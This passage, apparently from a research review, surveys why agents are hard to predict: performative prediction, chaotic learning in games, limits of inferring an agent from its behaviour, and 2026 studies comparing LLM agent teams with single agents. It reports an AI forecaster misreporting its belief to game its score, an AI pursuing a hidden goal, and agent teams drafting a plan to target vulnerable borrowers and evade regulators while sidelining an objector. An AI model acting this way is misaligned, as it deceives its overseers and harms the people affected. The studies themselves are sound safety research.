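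Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecaster can score poorly. Suppose an event becomes 1 point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point less likely if the forecast is higher. No single forecast can then be correct. A forecaster who chooses by coin toss between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, since the event happens about 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49% after the second. But the Brier score is 0.25, the worst that any fixed forecast could get here. A forecast of 0 would have reduced the probability of the event to 1% and scored 0.01.

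In Perdomo's terms, a forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes it led to. It is performatively optimal if it scores at least as well on the outcomes it leads to as any other forecast would on the outcomes that other forecast would lead to. The coin-tosser's forecasts are stable in the limit as the two values approach each other, but they are far from optimal. A developer who checks a deployed forecaster only against data collected since deployment is testing for stability, and cannot tell from that check whether a different forecast would have led to more predictable outcomes.

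A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out that forecasters rewarded for their scores can gain by making the outcome easier to predict, as well as by being accurate. Suppose an event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.5x when the forecast is x. A forecast of 40% matches the resulting probability and has an average Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A forecast of 0 reduces the probability to 20% and scores 0.20. An AI forecaster trained only to get the best score would therefore forecast 0 while expecting a 20% chance of the event.

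### Several forecasters of the same outcome

When several forecasters influence an outcome, the group may overshoot even if each forecaster is cautious enough alone. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) gives the example of hedge funds that all forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. Each fund's influence corresponds to its capital, and the group's influence is the sum of the individual funds' influences.

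A simplified version with a single number to forecast shows what goes wrong. Suppose that each forecaster corrects half of its last error, as in the bottom row of the table, and that each one's forecast pushes the outcome the other way with a weight of 0.8. With n forecasters who start from the same forecast, each round multiplies the error by

0.5 − 0.4n

which is 0.1 for one forecaster, −0.3 for two, −0.7 for three and −1.1 for four. Three forecasters converge and four diverge, although no individual has changed its method.

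In Piliouras and Yu's model, each forecaster divides a fixed total weight among several pieces of evidence and gradually shifts it towards whatever would have reduced the last error. They prove that forecasts converge to a stable and optimal point if the forecasters learn slowly enough relative to their collective influence. For any fixed learning rate, they also construct cases that become chaotic once the collective influence is large enough. Because the weights must stay between 0 and 1, overshooting cannot grow forever as it does in the simplified version, and the forecasts wander within bounds. They find starting points from which the forecasts repeat every three rounds, and by a classical theorem such a cycle implies chaos.

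The theorem guarantees infinitely many starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. These could in principle be a negligible fraction of all starting points, so a typical market might not behave this way, although Piliouras and Yu's simulations did show chaotic behaviour. Even a single forecaster can produce chaos if it has enough influence. The result does not apply if forecasters learn more slowly as their combined influence grows, but this requires each of them to know roughly how much influence the others have.

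### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

Players in a game have to act on their predictions, and the other players can see those actions. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that this can make good prediction impossible for perfectly rational players, whatever learning rule they use.

Their example is a daily game of matching pennies, in which A and B each show heads or tails. A wins an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, B wins a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's. Suppose A expects B to show tails and therefore shows tails for certain. If B predicts well, B foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong. The same problem arises whenever both players' choices are certain, so both can predict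 well only if at least one chooses at random.

A rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails are exactly equally attractive. If B expects heads from A with probability 0.127, B will choose at random only if B's liking for cones, chips, coke and milkshakes satisfies one particular equation. Foster and Young assume that each player's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game begins. After ten days, B could have seen only finitely many histories, so B could have made only finitely many predictions, and there are only finitely many equations to satisfy. The probability that B's tastes satisfy any of them is zero, just as a dart has no chance of hitting one of a few exact points on a board.

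This simple argument covers players who care only about the current round. Patient players might accept a loss now to influence the other player later, so they need a longer proof. If both predicted well for a long stretch, neither could expect to win much from the other, because one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. Both would then have to randomise in every round, since the other player could easily profit from a strong lean towards heads. Randomising for that long again requires payoffs that have probability zero. The theorem covers two-player games that are nearly zero-sum and have only a small uncertainty about payoffs. Every equilibrium of the game must also require both players to randomise over all their actions. Under these conditions, with probability 1, at least one player's forecasts keep missing the other's true probabilities, and play does not come close to an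 equilibrium.

The proof does not cover players who sometimes make mistakes. In the noisy models of the previous section, a player who slightly prefers heads still shows tails some of the time, so random play no longer requires exact indifference. The theorem may therefore apply poorly to people, who choose erratically, and better to software that always takes the best-scoring action. It also assumes that players learn only from each other's actions, whereas a developer may be able to read another agent's code or test copies of it.

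Another escape depends on the players' initial beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if those beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. Foster and Young repeat John Nachbar's objection that this condition, called a "grain of truth", is hard to meet. Suppose A and B each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Acting on these beliefs, each shows heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, a strategy neither had considered possible.

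### Learning that never settles

Foster and Young's players optimise perfectly. Other researchers have studied whether players who follow simple learning rules settle into stable behaviour. Yuzuru Sato and colleagues found that their behaviour can be chaotic even in small games. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting point grow into large ones, even if the rules involve no randomness. If an error doubles every round, a forecaster who knows the starting point to one part in a million has about 20 rounds before the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 rounds.

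To find out how common this is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games with 50 moves per player and random payoffs. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it each round:

Q ← (1 − m)Q + the move's expected payoff against the other player's current strategy

The parameter m is the fraction of past experience that the player forgets each round. The player chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(ηQ), where Q is the move's score and η is the player's sensitivity to differences in the scores. Galla and Farmer also varied how strongly one player's gains were correlated with the other's losses.

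In the games Galla and Farmer studied, players' strategies usually settled when the players forgot quickly and one's gain was the other's loss. When players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, the strategies tended to cycle or move chaotically. In the most complicated cases, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then become one of the most likely. An observer could learn to forecast a simple cycle by finding a similar moment in the past and seeing what followed. But when chaos involves many moves at once, a similar moment may not recur in any reasonable amount of data. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that some games cannot be learned by any method that relies on past play.

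Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to more players. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, they calculate that strategies settle only if

m/η > √(e × (n − 1))

where n is the number of players and e is about 2.718. In the units of their model, the ratio of forgetting to sensitivity has to exceed 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. Suppose that one player's strategy changes slightly. The change alters the payoffs of the n − 1 others, who adjust their own strategies, and their adjustments come back to the first player as new changes in payoffs. Forgetting and insensitivity damp these disturbances. More players mean more disturbances to damp, and because random disturbances partly cancel, their combined size grows with the square root of n − 1 and not with n − 1 itself.

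As more players join a competitive game, play fails to settle over an ever wider range of forgetting, sensitivity and competitiveness. When players' payoffs rise and fall together, play usually does settle, but if players have long memories it can settle in many different places, and small differences at the start can determine which. A forecaster could then be sure that play will settle without knowing what the players will end up doing.

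These results are weaker than the theorems above. Sanders and colleagues use approximate methods from statistical physics, and their simulations go only up to five players with four moves each, because ten players with ten moves each would require a hundred billion random payoffs. Their calculations matched the simulations well for two players and less closely for five.

Even the finding about memory depends on a detail of the learning rule. With Galla and Farmer's rule, a steady payoff of 1 builds up a score of 10 if m is 0.1 and 100 if m is 0.01, so players with longer memories also react more sharply. In *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, by Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024), players average past rewards instead of adding them up, which keeps the score at 1, and long memory helps learning to settle. The model has many players with two options each, and some players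 benefit from one another while others compete. Where cooperation prevails, players learn to do fairly well on average, though clearly worse than an all-knowing planner could arrange. Nobody can predict which of them will do better than the rest, even when all the relationships are known and fixed.

### Questions with no general answer

Chaos prevents reliable long-term prediction when the starting point is known only approximately. Gabriel Andrade, Rafael Frongillo and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2022 that even exact knowledge may not be enough. They showed that the replicator equation, applied to an ordinary game with a table of payoffs, can simulate any computer program. Determining whether play will ever reach a certain region can then require determining whether a program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do. The question about play is therefore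 undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every game and starting point.

The theorem depends heavily on the words "every" and "ever". A forecaster can still find the answer for many particular games, and can simulate the next thousand rounds of play as precisely as the task requires. The theorem does not apply to questions with a deadline, such as whether a group of agents will stay within safe limits for a week.

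### Real games and long-run averages

How much the results on chaos matter in practice depends on whether real games resemble random ones. In a random game, the payoffs of neighbouring moves are unrelated. In the guessing game, a guess of 36 does about as well as a guess of 37, and on a road every extra driver slows down the rest. Galla and Farmer reply that any given game is a possible draw from their random collection, so one can look up its likely behaviour. But a possible draw need not behave like a typical one, just as a deck sorted by suit is a possible result of shuffling but differs from most shuffled decks. Piliouras and Yu's model has the structure of a congestion game, which let them prove that slow learners converge in it. Galla and Farmer do have some evidence on the learning rules, since the values of m and η that fit people in experiments lie near or inside the chaotic range,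 but most of those experiments used games with few moves.

Long-run averages can be predictable even when individual steps are not. Foster and Young stress that their theorem is about the players, and that an outside observer may still find regularities. One example is fictitious play in matching pennies, where each player assumes that the other will keep showing heads as often as in the past, and picks the best reply. The players never learn to predict each other's next move this way, but the overall shares of heads and tails approach the equilibrium. The overreacting drivers with the reaction 1.1 − 1.2x are a simpler case. Once they all switch roads every day, a forecast that repeats yesterday's outcome is wrong by 100 percentage points, while a forecast that road A will carry half of the traffic over the year is exactly right. The yearly forecast is good enough for planning repairs to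 the road surface, but it doesn't help prevent jams, since one of the roads is jammed every day.

### From past behaviour to new settings

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an observer who has watched a single agent in one setting can predict its behaviour in a new one. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of cause and effect, always takes the action it expects to be best, and correctly predicts the results of every action in the original setting. The observer sees the agent's actions and their results but not its internal model.

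In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the old setting, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. In the new setting, every patient takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. One would expect the AI to choose treatment 1, but the data do not guarantee it. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good. The AI may believe that a given treatment would then work for all of them or for none:

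| | Known from the 40% | Possible from the other 60% | Believed success rate in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 0 to 60% | 20% to 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0 to 60% | 40% to 100% |

From the AI's point of view, treatment 1 could therefore be anything from 40 points worse to 80 points better than treatment 0. Both extremes fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds are tight, meaning that no analysis of the same data could narrow them.

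The same arithmetic shows how much testing would be enough. If treatment 1 works for everyone with good blood pressure and treatment 0 works for half of them, an observer can rule out treatment 0 once more than two-thirds of the patients in the old setting have good blood pressure, because even the most favourable belief about how treatment 0 works for the other patients cannot make up the difference. Data from several settings narrow the bounds further, and an experiment that gives patients the second drug before the AI is released would remove the gap.

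The observer in this example at least knows what will change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that past behaviour rules out nothing if the agent learns that something will be different and the observer does not know how. Some knowledge of the new setting helps, but it may not be enough. When the same AI moves to older patients, of whom 90% instead of 40% have high blood pressure, the bounds are still too weak to rule out either treatment. The bounds also widen if the AI's beliefs can differ slightly from the facts. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the AI could consider treatment 1 up to 55 points worse than treatment 0, instead of 40. If the AI is pursuing a hidden goal with no known relation to the one its developers measure, there are no bounds.

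These bounds apply to mixed groups because new partners change the agent's setting. Suppose an AI negotiator has always dealt with people who accept a first offer 40% of the time, and now meets software that accepts every first offer. The observer is in the same position as with the second drug. If the observer has no idea how the new partners will behave, the result for unknown changes applies instead. In either case, the practical answer is to test the agent with the partners it will meet, or with others that behave like them.

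Bellot and colleagues' standard is demanding because a single conceivable internal model, however strange, is enough to break a guarantee. A forecaster who only wants to be probably right can give more weight to simple or likely models and will often predict the agent correctly. Evidence from inside the system could also narrow the range of possible models. But watching the agent for longer in the old setting cannot turn a probable prediction into a guaranteed one.

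### Rounding errors in a single language model

People sometimes use the word chaos for a different problem, which affects a language model even when it works alone. Computers round the result of each calculation, and the order of the calculations can vary between runs and between machines, so the same model may give different answers to the same prompt.

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured this in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They made minute changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model and recorded how the final internal state changed. Most of the smallest changes had no effect because rounding erased them. A few set off a cascade in the early layers and changed the final state by far more than the original change, though usually still by a small amount in absolute terms. With larger changes, the shift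 in the final state reflected the real difference in the input, and rounding no longer mattered much.

Such jumps affect the text mainly when two candidates for the next word are almost tied. Islam and colleagues created a near-tie by altering the internal representation of "The capital of France is". They then made further changes over a fine grid, moving at most 0.00000001 in each of two directions. The top-ranked word differed between about 16% of neighbouring points, and no smooth border separated the two words' regions. Without the initial alteration, the right answer to this prompt should have a clear lead.

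Whether this unpredictability matters depends on what is being predicted. If the model always picks the most probable next word, a forecast of its exact words can fail at any near-tie. If it draws the next word at random according to the probabilities, rounding hardly changes the odds, since two nearly tied words are about equally likely on any machine. Engineers can also reduce the problem by fixing the order of calculations or using more precise numbers. The strategies of Galla and Farmer's players can be chaotic even with perfect arithmetic, so neither measure would remove that chaos.

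When language models work together, rounding can change a word in one agent's message. This small disturbance dies out if the group is stable and grows if it is not. Islam and colleagues suspect that rounding causes a significant share of the failures reported in systems of several language-model agents, such as workflows in which 23% of joint tasks never reached a conclusion. They tested only single models, so they did not measure how often a changed word affects what a group does.

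## AI teams compared with the same model working alone

The simplest forecast is that a team of AI agents will do what a single agent would do with the same task. Developers rely on this forecast when they test a language model alone and then release a team built from it. In 2026, researchers checked this forecast by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model.

### One agent or nine

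Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars, discharging one costs 500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to treat at least 95% of the patients with sepsis, and the cost goal was to spend no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them. That costs an average of 1,445 dollars per patient even if nobody else is treated, and the cost goal allows only 14 treatments. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

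In the team, one agent acted as project manager, split the work into eight modules and gave each to a coding agent. The coders worked on shared files but could not message one another. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with one model per team, and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The safety score is the percentage of sepsis patients that the finished program treated. The table shows how far the teams' average score fell below the single agents' average, on this task and on a second one about news.

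| Model | Gap on the sepsis task (points) | Gap on the news task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

On the sepsis task, the average for a team of Sonnet 4.6 agents could have been predicted almost exactly by testing one agent alone. The same method would have been wrong by 59 percentage points, or 16 to 17 of the 28 patients, for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models.

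In the news task, the agents built a program that picks 50 of 90 articles to recommend. Half of the articles were misinformation, and these tended to attract the most readers, so the goal of at most 5% misinformation conflicted with the goal of 5 million views. The safety score was the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, and the two models with almost no gap on the sepsis task had large ones. A model's gap on one of these tasks was therefore a poor guide to its gap on the other. On a third set of tasks, which were ten requests for consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, Opus 4.7 had one in some cases, and the other models had smaller gaps.

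### Why the teams missed more patients

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves to the others a problem they would have dealt with if working alone. A coder who has finished one module may never run the whole program, and a coder who sees the program miss patients may assume that fixing it is someone else's job. The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than Mythos Preview did alone.

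Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because they were not randomly assigned and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so most of that gap must have another explanation.

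Having the manager, fellow coders or dedicated reviewers review each module did not reliably work. Large gaps remained even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. It worked better to make a coder the "safety lead", responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to edit any file, or to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

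| Change to the team | Average gain on the sepsis task (points) | Average gain on the news task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead alone more than closed the average gap on the sepsis task but did almost nothing on the news task, so a remedy that works on one task still needs to be tested on others. The combination was the most reliable. It raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 84 points. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the ordinary Mythos Preview team must have averaged 16% or less. An accurate program that just met the cost goal would have caught 50% of the cases, so a preference for saving money is unlikely to fully explain the low score. Many of these programs probably worked badly, and no agent had checked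 them.

### Other models and other teams

The tasks came from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with several of the same researchers. The study's ten consulting requests were based on cases in which US agencies had acted against companies. In one, a bank wants higher profits from lending and notes that poorer customers and some minorities bring in the most revenue through late fees and refinancing. A single agent running on Opus 4.1 refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer products. A team on the same model wrote a plan to target low-income areas and paperwork to defend it against regulators. Over all ten requests, teams scored 48 points lower than single agents on ethics, on a scale of 100, and 55 points higher on business value.

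Transcripts suggested two reasons why the teams scored lower on ethics than single agents. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics at all, and when an agent did object, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. A language model graded the proposals, but people who rated 74 of them without knowing their origin also scored the teams much lower on ethics, at 38 against 72 for single agents. Refusals by single agents explained only about a fifth of the gap.

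Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and different lines of communication, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the team's structure. It depended much more on the model. When Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1, the ethics gap fell from 48 points to about 5 on the consulting requests and from 15 to 1 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 14 on the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and agents running GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly.

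Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the successors to Opus 4.5, had sepsis gaps of 35 and 36 points in Srinivasan and colleagues' later study, so the results for Opus 4.5 don't show that newer models were solving the problem. The teams in the two studies also differed, since Shen and colleagues' coders had to approve one another's work. Opus 4.1, the only model in both studies, had a sepsis gap of 15 points in the earlier study and 5 in the later one. A measured gap therefore applies only to the model, kind of team and task it was measured on.

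### Speaking order

Even when the model, task and roles stay the same, the outcome can depend on the order in which the agents speak. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications in turn, as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. Each agent read the earlier opinions, and the last one decided. Teams built from a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, approved between 36% and 95% of the applications, depending on which of the 24 possible orders they used. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the range was 72% to 93%, so changing the order could reverse the decision on at least 1,250 applications.

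These figures come from the full results, and the main text gives narrower ranges, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Bajaj and colleagues also argue that larger models make such problems worse because they defer more to earlier opinions. But the effect of order on approval rates was almost two-thirds smaller with the large model than with the small one. The effect disappeared when the agents voted independently, but the small model that combined their votes then approved 98% of applications, almost regardless of credit score.

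The effect of speaking order also depends on what is being predicted. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, set up debates between one agent on a stronger model and two on a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds and answered multiple-choice questions by majority vote. When the two sides started with different answers and the team adopted one of them, it chose the stronger agent's answer 80% of the time if that agent spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. The teams' accuracy differed by only about 2 points, at 68.8% and 66.4% respectively. Both figures are higher than the 62.3% the stronger agent scored alone, so a model can also do better in a team than its solo test suggests.

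Later speakers sometimes have the advantage. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), agents with conflicting preferences planned a group trip, and they accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than those from the first, perhaps because later speakers had already heard the objections. When the preferences were similar, speaking order made no significant difference. A developer can test all 24 speaking orders of a four-agent team, but an eight-agent team has 40,320, so for larger teams the developer has to test a random sample.

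### Agents that serve different people

The teams described so far worked for a single client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinating agent serve everyone. It tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run jobs overnight on a shared budget that is too small for all the jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

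Agents in larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four did anything at all, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. The number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6, although the larger teams also had different jobs to run. This drop would have been hard to predict from a test with four agents.

Messaging helped in that setting but could hurt in another, where agents for urgent patients had to find appointments at a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 agents that shared only the calendar and patient notes succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with about 70% when they could also message one another. Separate agents could also outperform a coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before the call ended, the success rate of the Opus 5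 team with messaging rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

In a third setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip for their users, one of whom had a particular request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message reached its context. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73% succeeded when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, but 46% succeeded when they were simply run again. A single run, successful or not, is therefore weak evidence of how such a team usually behaves.

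Sometimes even a perfect record of how single agents respond would not be enough to predict how a group will perform. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose which shared resources to request, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers put a number in each agent's prompt. In one condition all members of a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw different numbers. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together. Agents on a model called Sol requested the resource labelled A 160 times out of 216 when their group saw the same number, and 158 times when it saw different numbers. Yet groups that saw the same number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while groups that saw different numbers completed 7.25.

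Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed this difference, because each prompt appeared equally often in both conditions. Forecasts computed from individual response functions must therefore also account for how the agents' choices vary together. Agents on Haiku, however, did not respond to the numbers and requested A in every condition.

### Hundreds of agents

Running hundreds of language-model agents for many rounds is expensive. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided most of the cost by asking a model once for a strategy and having it turn the strategy into a short program. The programs then played without the model, and a developer could read and test them before use. The researchers collected 9,216 programs from three inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half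 the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half asked for a selfish one.

The programs played social dilemmas, games in which a player's interest conflicts with the group's, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each player either keeps one point or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all the players. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 2 points, and if nobody does, each ends up with 1. But a player who contributes gets back only half of their own point in a group of 4, and less than a hundredth of it in a group of 256.

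With the Claude and GPT programs, total payoffs collapsed when the share of group-minded programs fell to around 40%. Gemini's programs did well in this game even when all of them came from selfish prompts. In a game about a renewable resource, such as a forest, Gemini's programs also did well in groups of 4, whatever the mix of selfish and group-minded programs. In groups of 64, however, they achieved only half of the possible gain even when all of them were group-minded. A developer who tested only small groups would have judged Gemini the safest choice for this game.

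Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copy the model and type of prompt of more successful users, much as people copy role models in the ultimatum game described earlier. On a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%), the three games ended at 65%, 57% and 91% when users met in groups of 4, and at 4%, 23% and 15% when they met in groups of 64. As in the ultimatum game, the exact results depended on the assumed intensity of selection, and the researchers present them as indications of risk, not precise predictions.

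### Cooperation games as a forecast of team performance

Full team tests are slow, so a faster substitute would be useful. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether a model's play in cooperation games predicted the accuracy, quality and completeness of its reports. In the study, 41 open models played six games. The same models then worked in a chain of four small teams that analysed data and wrote a scientific report on a shared budget.

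Models' behaviour in one game was consistently associated with how well they wrote reports. Players in this game draw on a common pool to improve their own work, and all of them fail if any group's output is too low, so they need to take enough but leave enough for the others. Models that took more wrote worse reports. For each standard deviation increase in the amount taken, accuracy was 2 points lower, quality 16 points lower and completeness 23 points lower, each out of 100. The association remained after adjusting for the model's size and its scores on three tests of general ability.

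The other games are harder to interpret. Models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Models that took more from a shared resource in one game wrote much better reports, but those that took more in a nearly identical game with fines wrote much worse ones. Large opposite effects from two similar measures often mean that a regression cannot separate them, and this one estimated the effects of 11 characteristics from only 41 models. Sealed forecasts for models outside the original 41 would be a stronger test. Better play also doesn't necessarily cause better teamwork. Prompting agents to consider what the others were thinking improved their play but not the accuracy or quality of their reports.

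This result is compatible with the failures of single-agent tests, because ten copies of a model played each game together. Kumar and colleagues tested a small group as a guide to a more complicated one. The games are also quick to run. All six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task, so twenty repetitions of the games took about as long as three science runs.

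### What the experiments leave out

Most of these teams were copies of one model, whereas in practice agents from different companies may interact. The researchers also chose tasks with built-in conflicts between goals or users, so the results show what teams do when such a conflict arises, but not how often one arises in ordinary work. Most teams also disbanded after one task, so their agents had no chance to build a reputation or learn from an earlier failure.

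Above all, no people worked in the teams. The researchers who wanted jobs run overnight existed only as opening messages, so they could not notice a stalled job and step in. Nobody inspected the sepsis programs before they ran on the test patients' records. In a hospital, a doctor or engineer might have run the program and found the fault, or assumed that nine agents had already checked it. These experiments did not measure which is more likely.

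## Forecasting a population of AI agents from measurements of one agent

A test of one agent working alone often fails to predict what a team will do, partly because the agent has no other agents to respond to. Researchers can simulate the others by telling a language model what the members of a group have supposedly done and asking what it will do. They repeat the question until they can estimate the probability of each answer, then change the actions they describe and ask again. Together, the estimates make up the agent's response function.

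The group's behaviour can then be calculated from the measured responses of one agent. Suppose that 60% of a group supports an option, and that an agent who sees 60% support chooses the option 65% of the time. Support will then rise towards 65%, which changes how the agents respond. Support stops changing only when agents choose the option at the same rate as the support they see, for example when agents who see 90% support choose it 90% of the time. A mean-field forecast replaces all the other agents with their average and solves for such a level. The equation has the same form as r(x) = x, the condition for a correct public forecast, but here the agents respond to one another instead of to an announcement.

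### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, applied this method to a choice with nothing at stake. Each agent supports one of two options with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". At each step the researchers pick an agent at random, show it a list of the other agents' current choices and ask which option it wants to support. Let m be the share of the group supporting k minus the share supporting z, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing k was close to

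P(m) = (tanh(bm) + 1)/2

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number b, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At b = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and at a very high b an agent almost always joins the larger side.

If every agent chooses k with probability P, the new value of m is P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1, which equals tanh(bm). A value of m therefore reproduces itself if

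m = tanh(bm)

An even split (m = 0) always satisfies this equation, but it may not last. When m is small, tanh(bm) is almost equal to bm, so each round multiplies the majority by about b. The majority shrinks if b is below 1 and grows if b is above 1. The table shows a group that starts with 60% support for k, assuming for simplicity that all the agents update at once.

| b | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the end |
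|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 57.9% | 56.3% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 64.6% | 70.6% | 77.4% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 60% | 76.9% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

When b is above 1, the group forms a lasting majority but does not necessarily reach full agreement. Even in a unanimous group, each agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2b), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2b) dissenters at any time. That number is below one only if b is greater than (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

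De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that b usually fell as the group grew. Llama 3 70B dropped below the threshold for full agreement at about 30 agents, GPT-4o at about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above it at 1,000, the largest size they tried. Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement on newer models and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 reliably identified even a slight majority at every group size.

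Itkin also found a likely reason for the decline in GPT-4o's b. It stopped falling when the prompt gave the totals for each side as well as the list, so the model had apparently been losing count in long lists rather than becoming less inclined to follow the majority. A developer could therefore change how a group behaves by adding a tally to the prompt. DeepSeek's b stayed at about 1.9 in groups of all sizes. By the formula above, that gives full agreement only in groups of up to about 45, so Itkin's description of DeepSeek as having no size limit holds only for a lasting majority.

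### Preferences and tipping points

Most real options mean something to a language model, so it may prefer one of them whatever the others do. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add a preference h to the rule:

P(m) = (tanh(b(m + h)) + 1)/2

They fitted it to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from cats versus dogs to opposing views on immigration, and it described almost all of them well.

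Suppose that b is 2 and h is 0.1 in favour of option A. An agent that sees an evenly divided group then picks A 60% of the time. Support for A can hold steady at 99%, 40% or 3.5%, but 40% is a tipping point, above which support climbs to 99% and below which it falls to 3.5%. Even a forecaster who knows the agents' preference exactly cannot reliably predict the outcome without knowing where the group started. If the preference is stronger than about 0.27, the low level disappears and the group always ends up supporting A.

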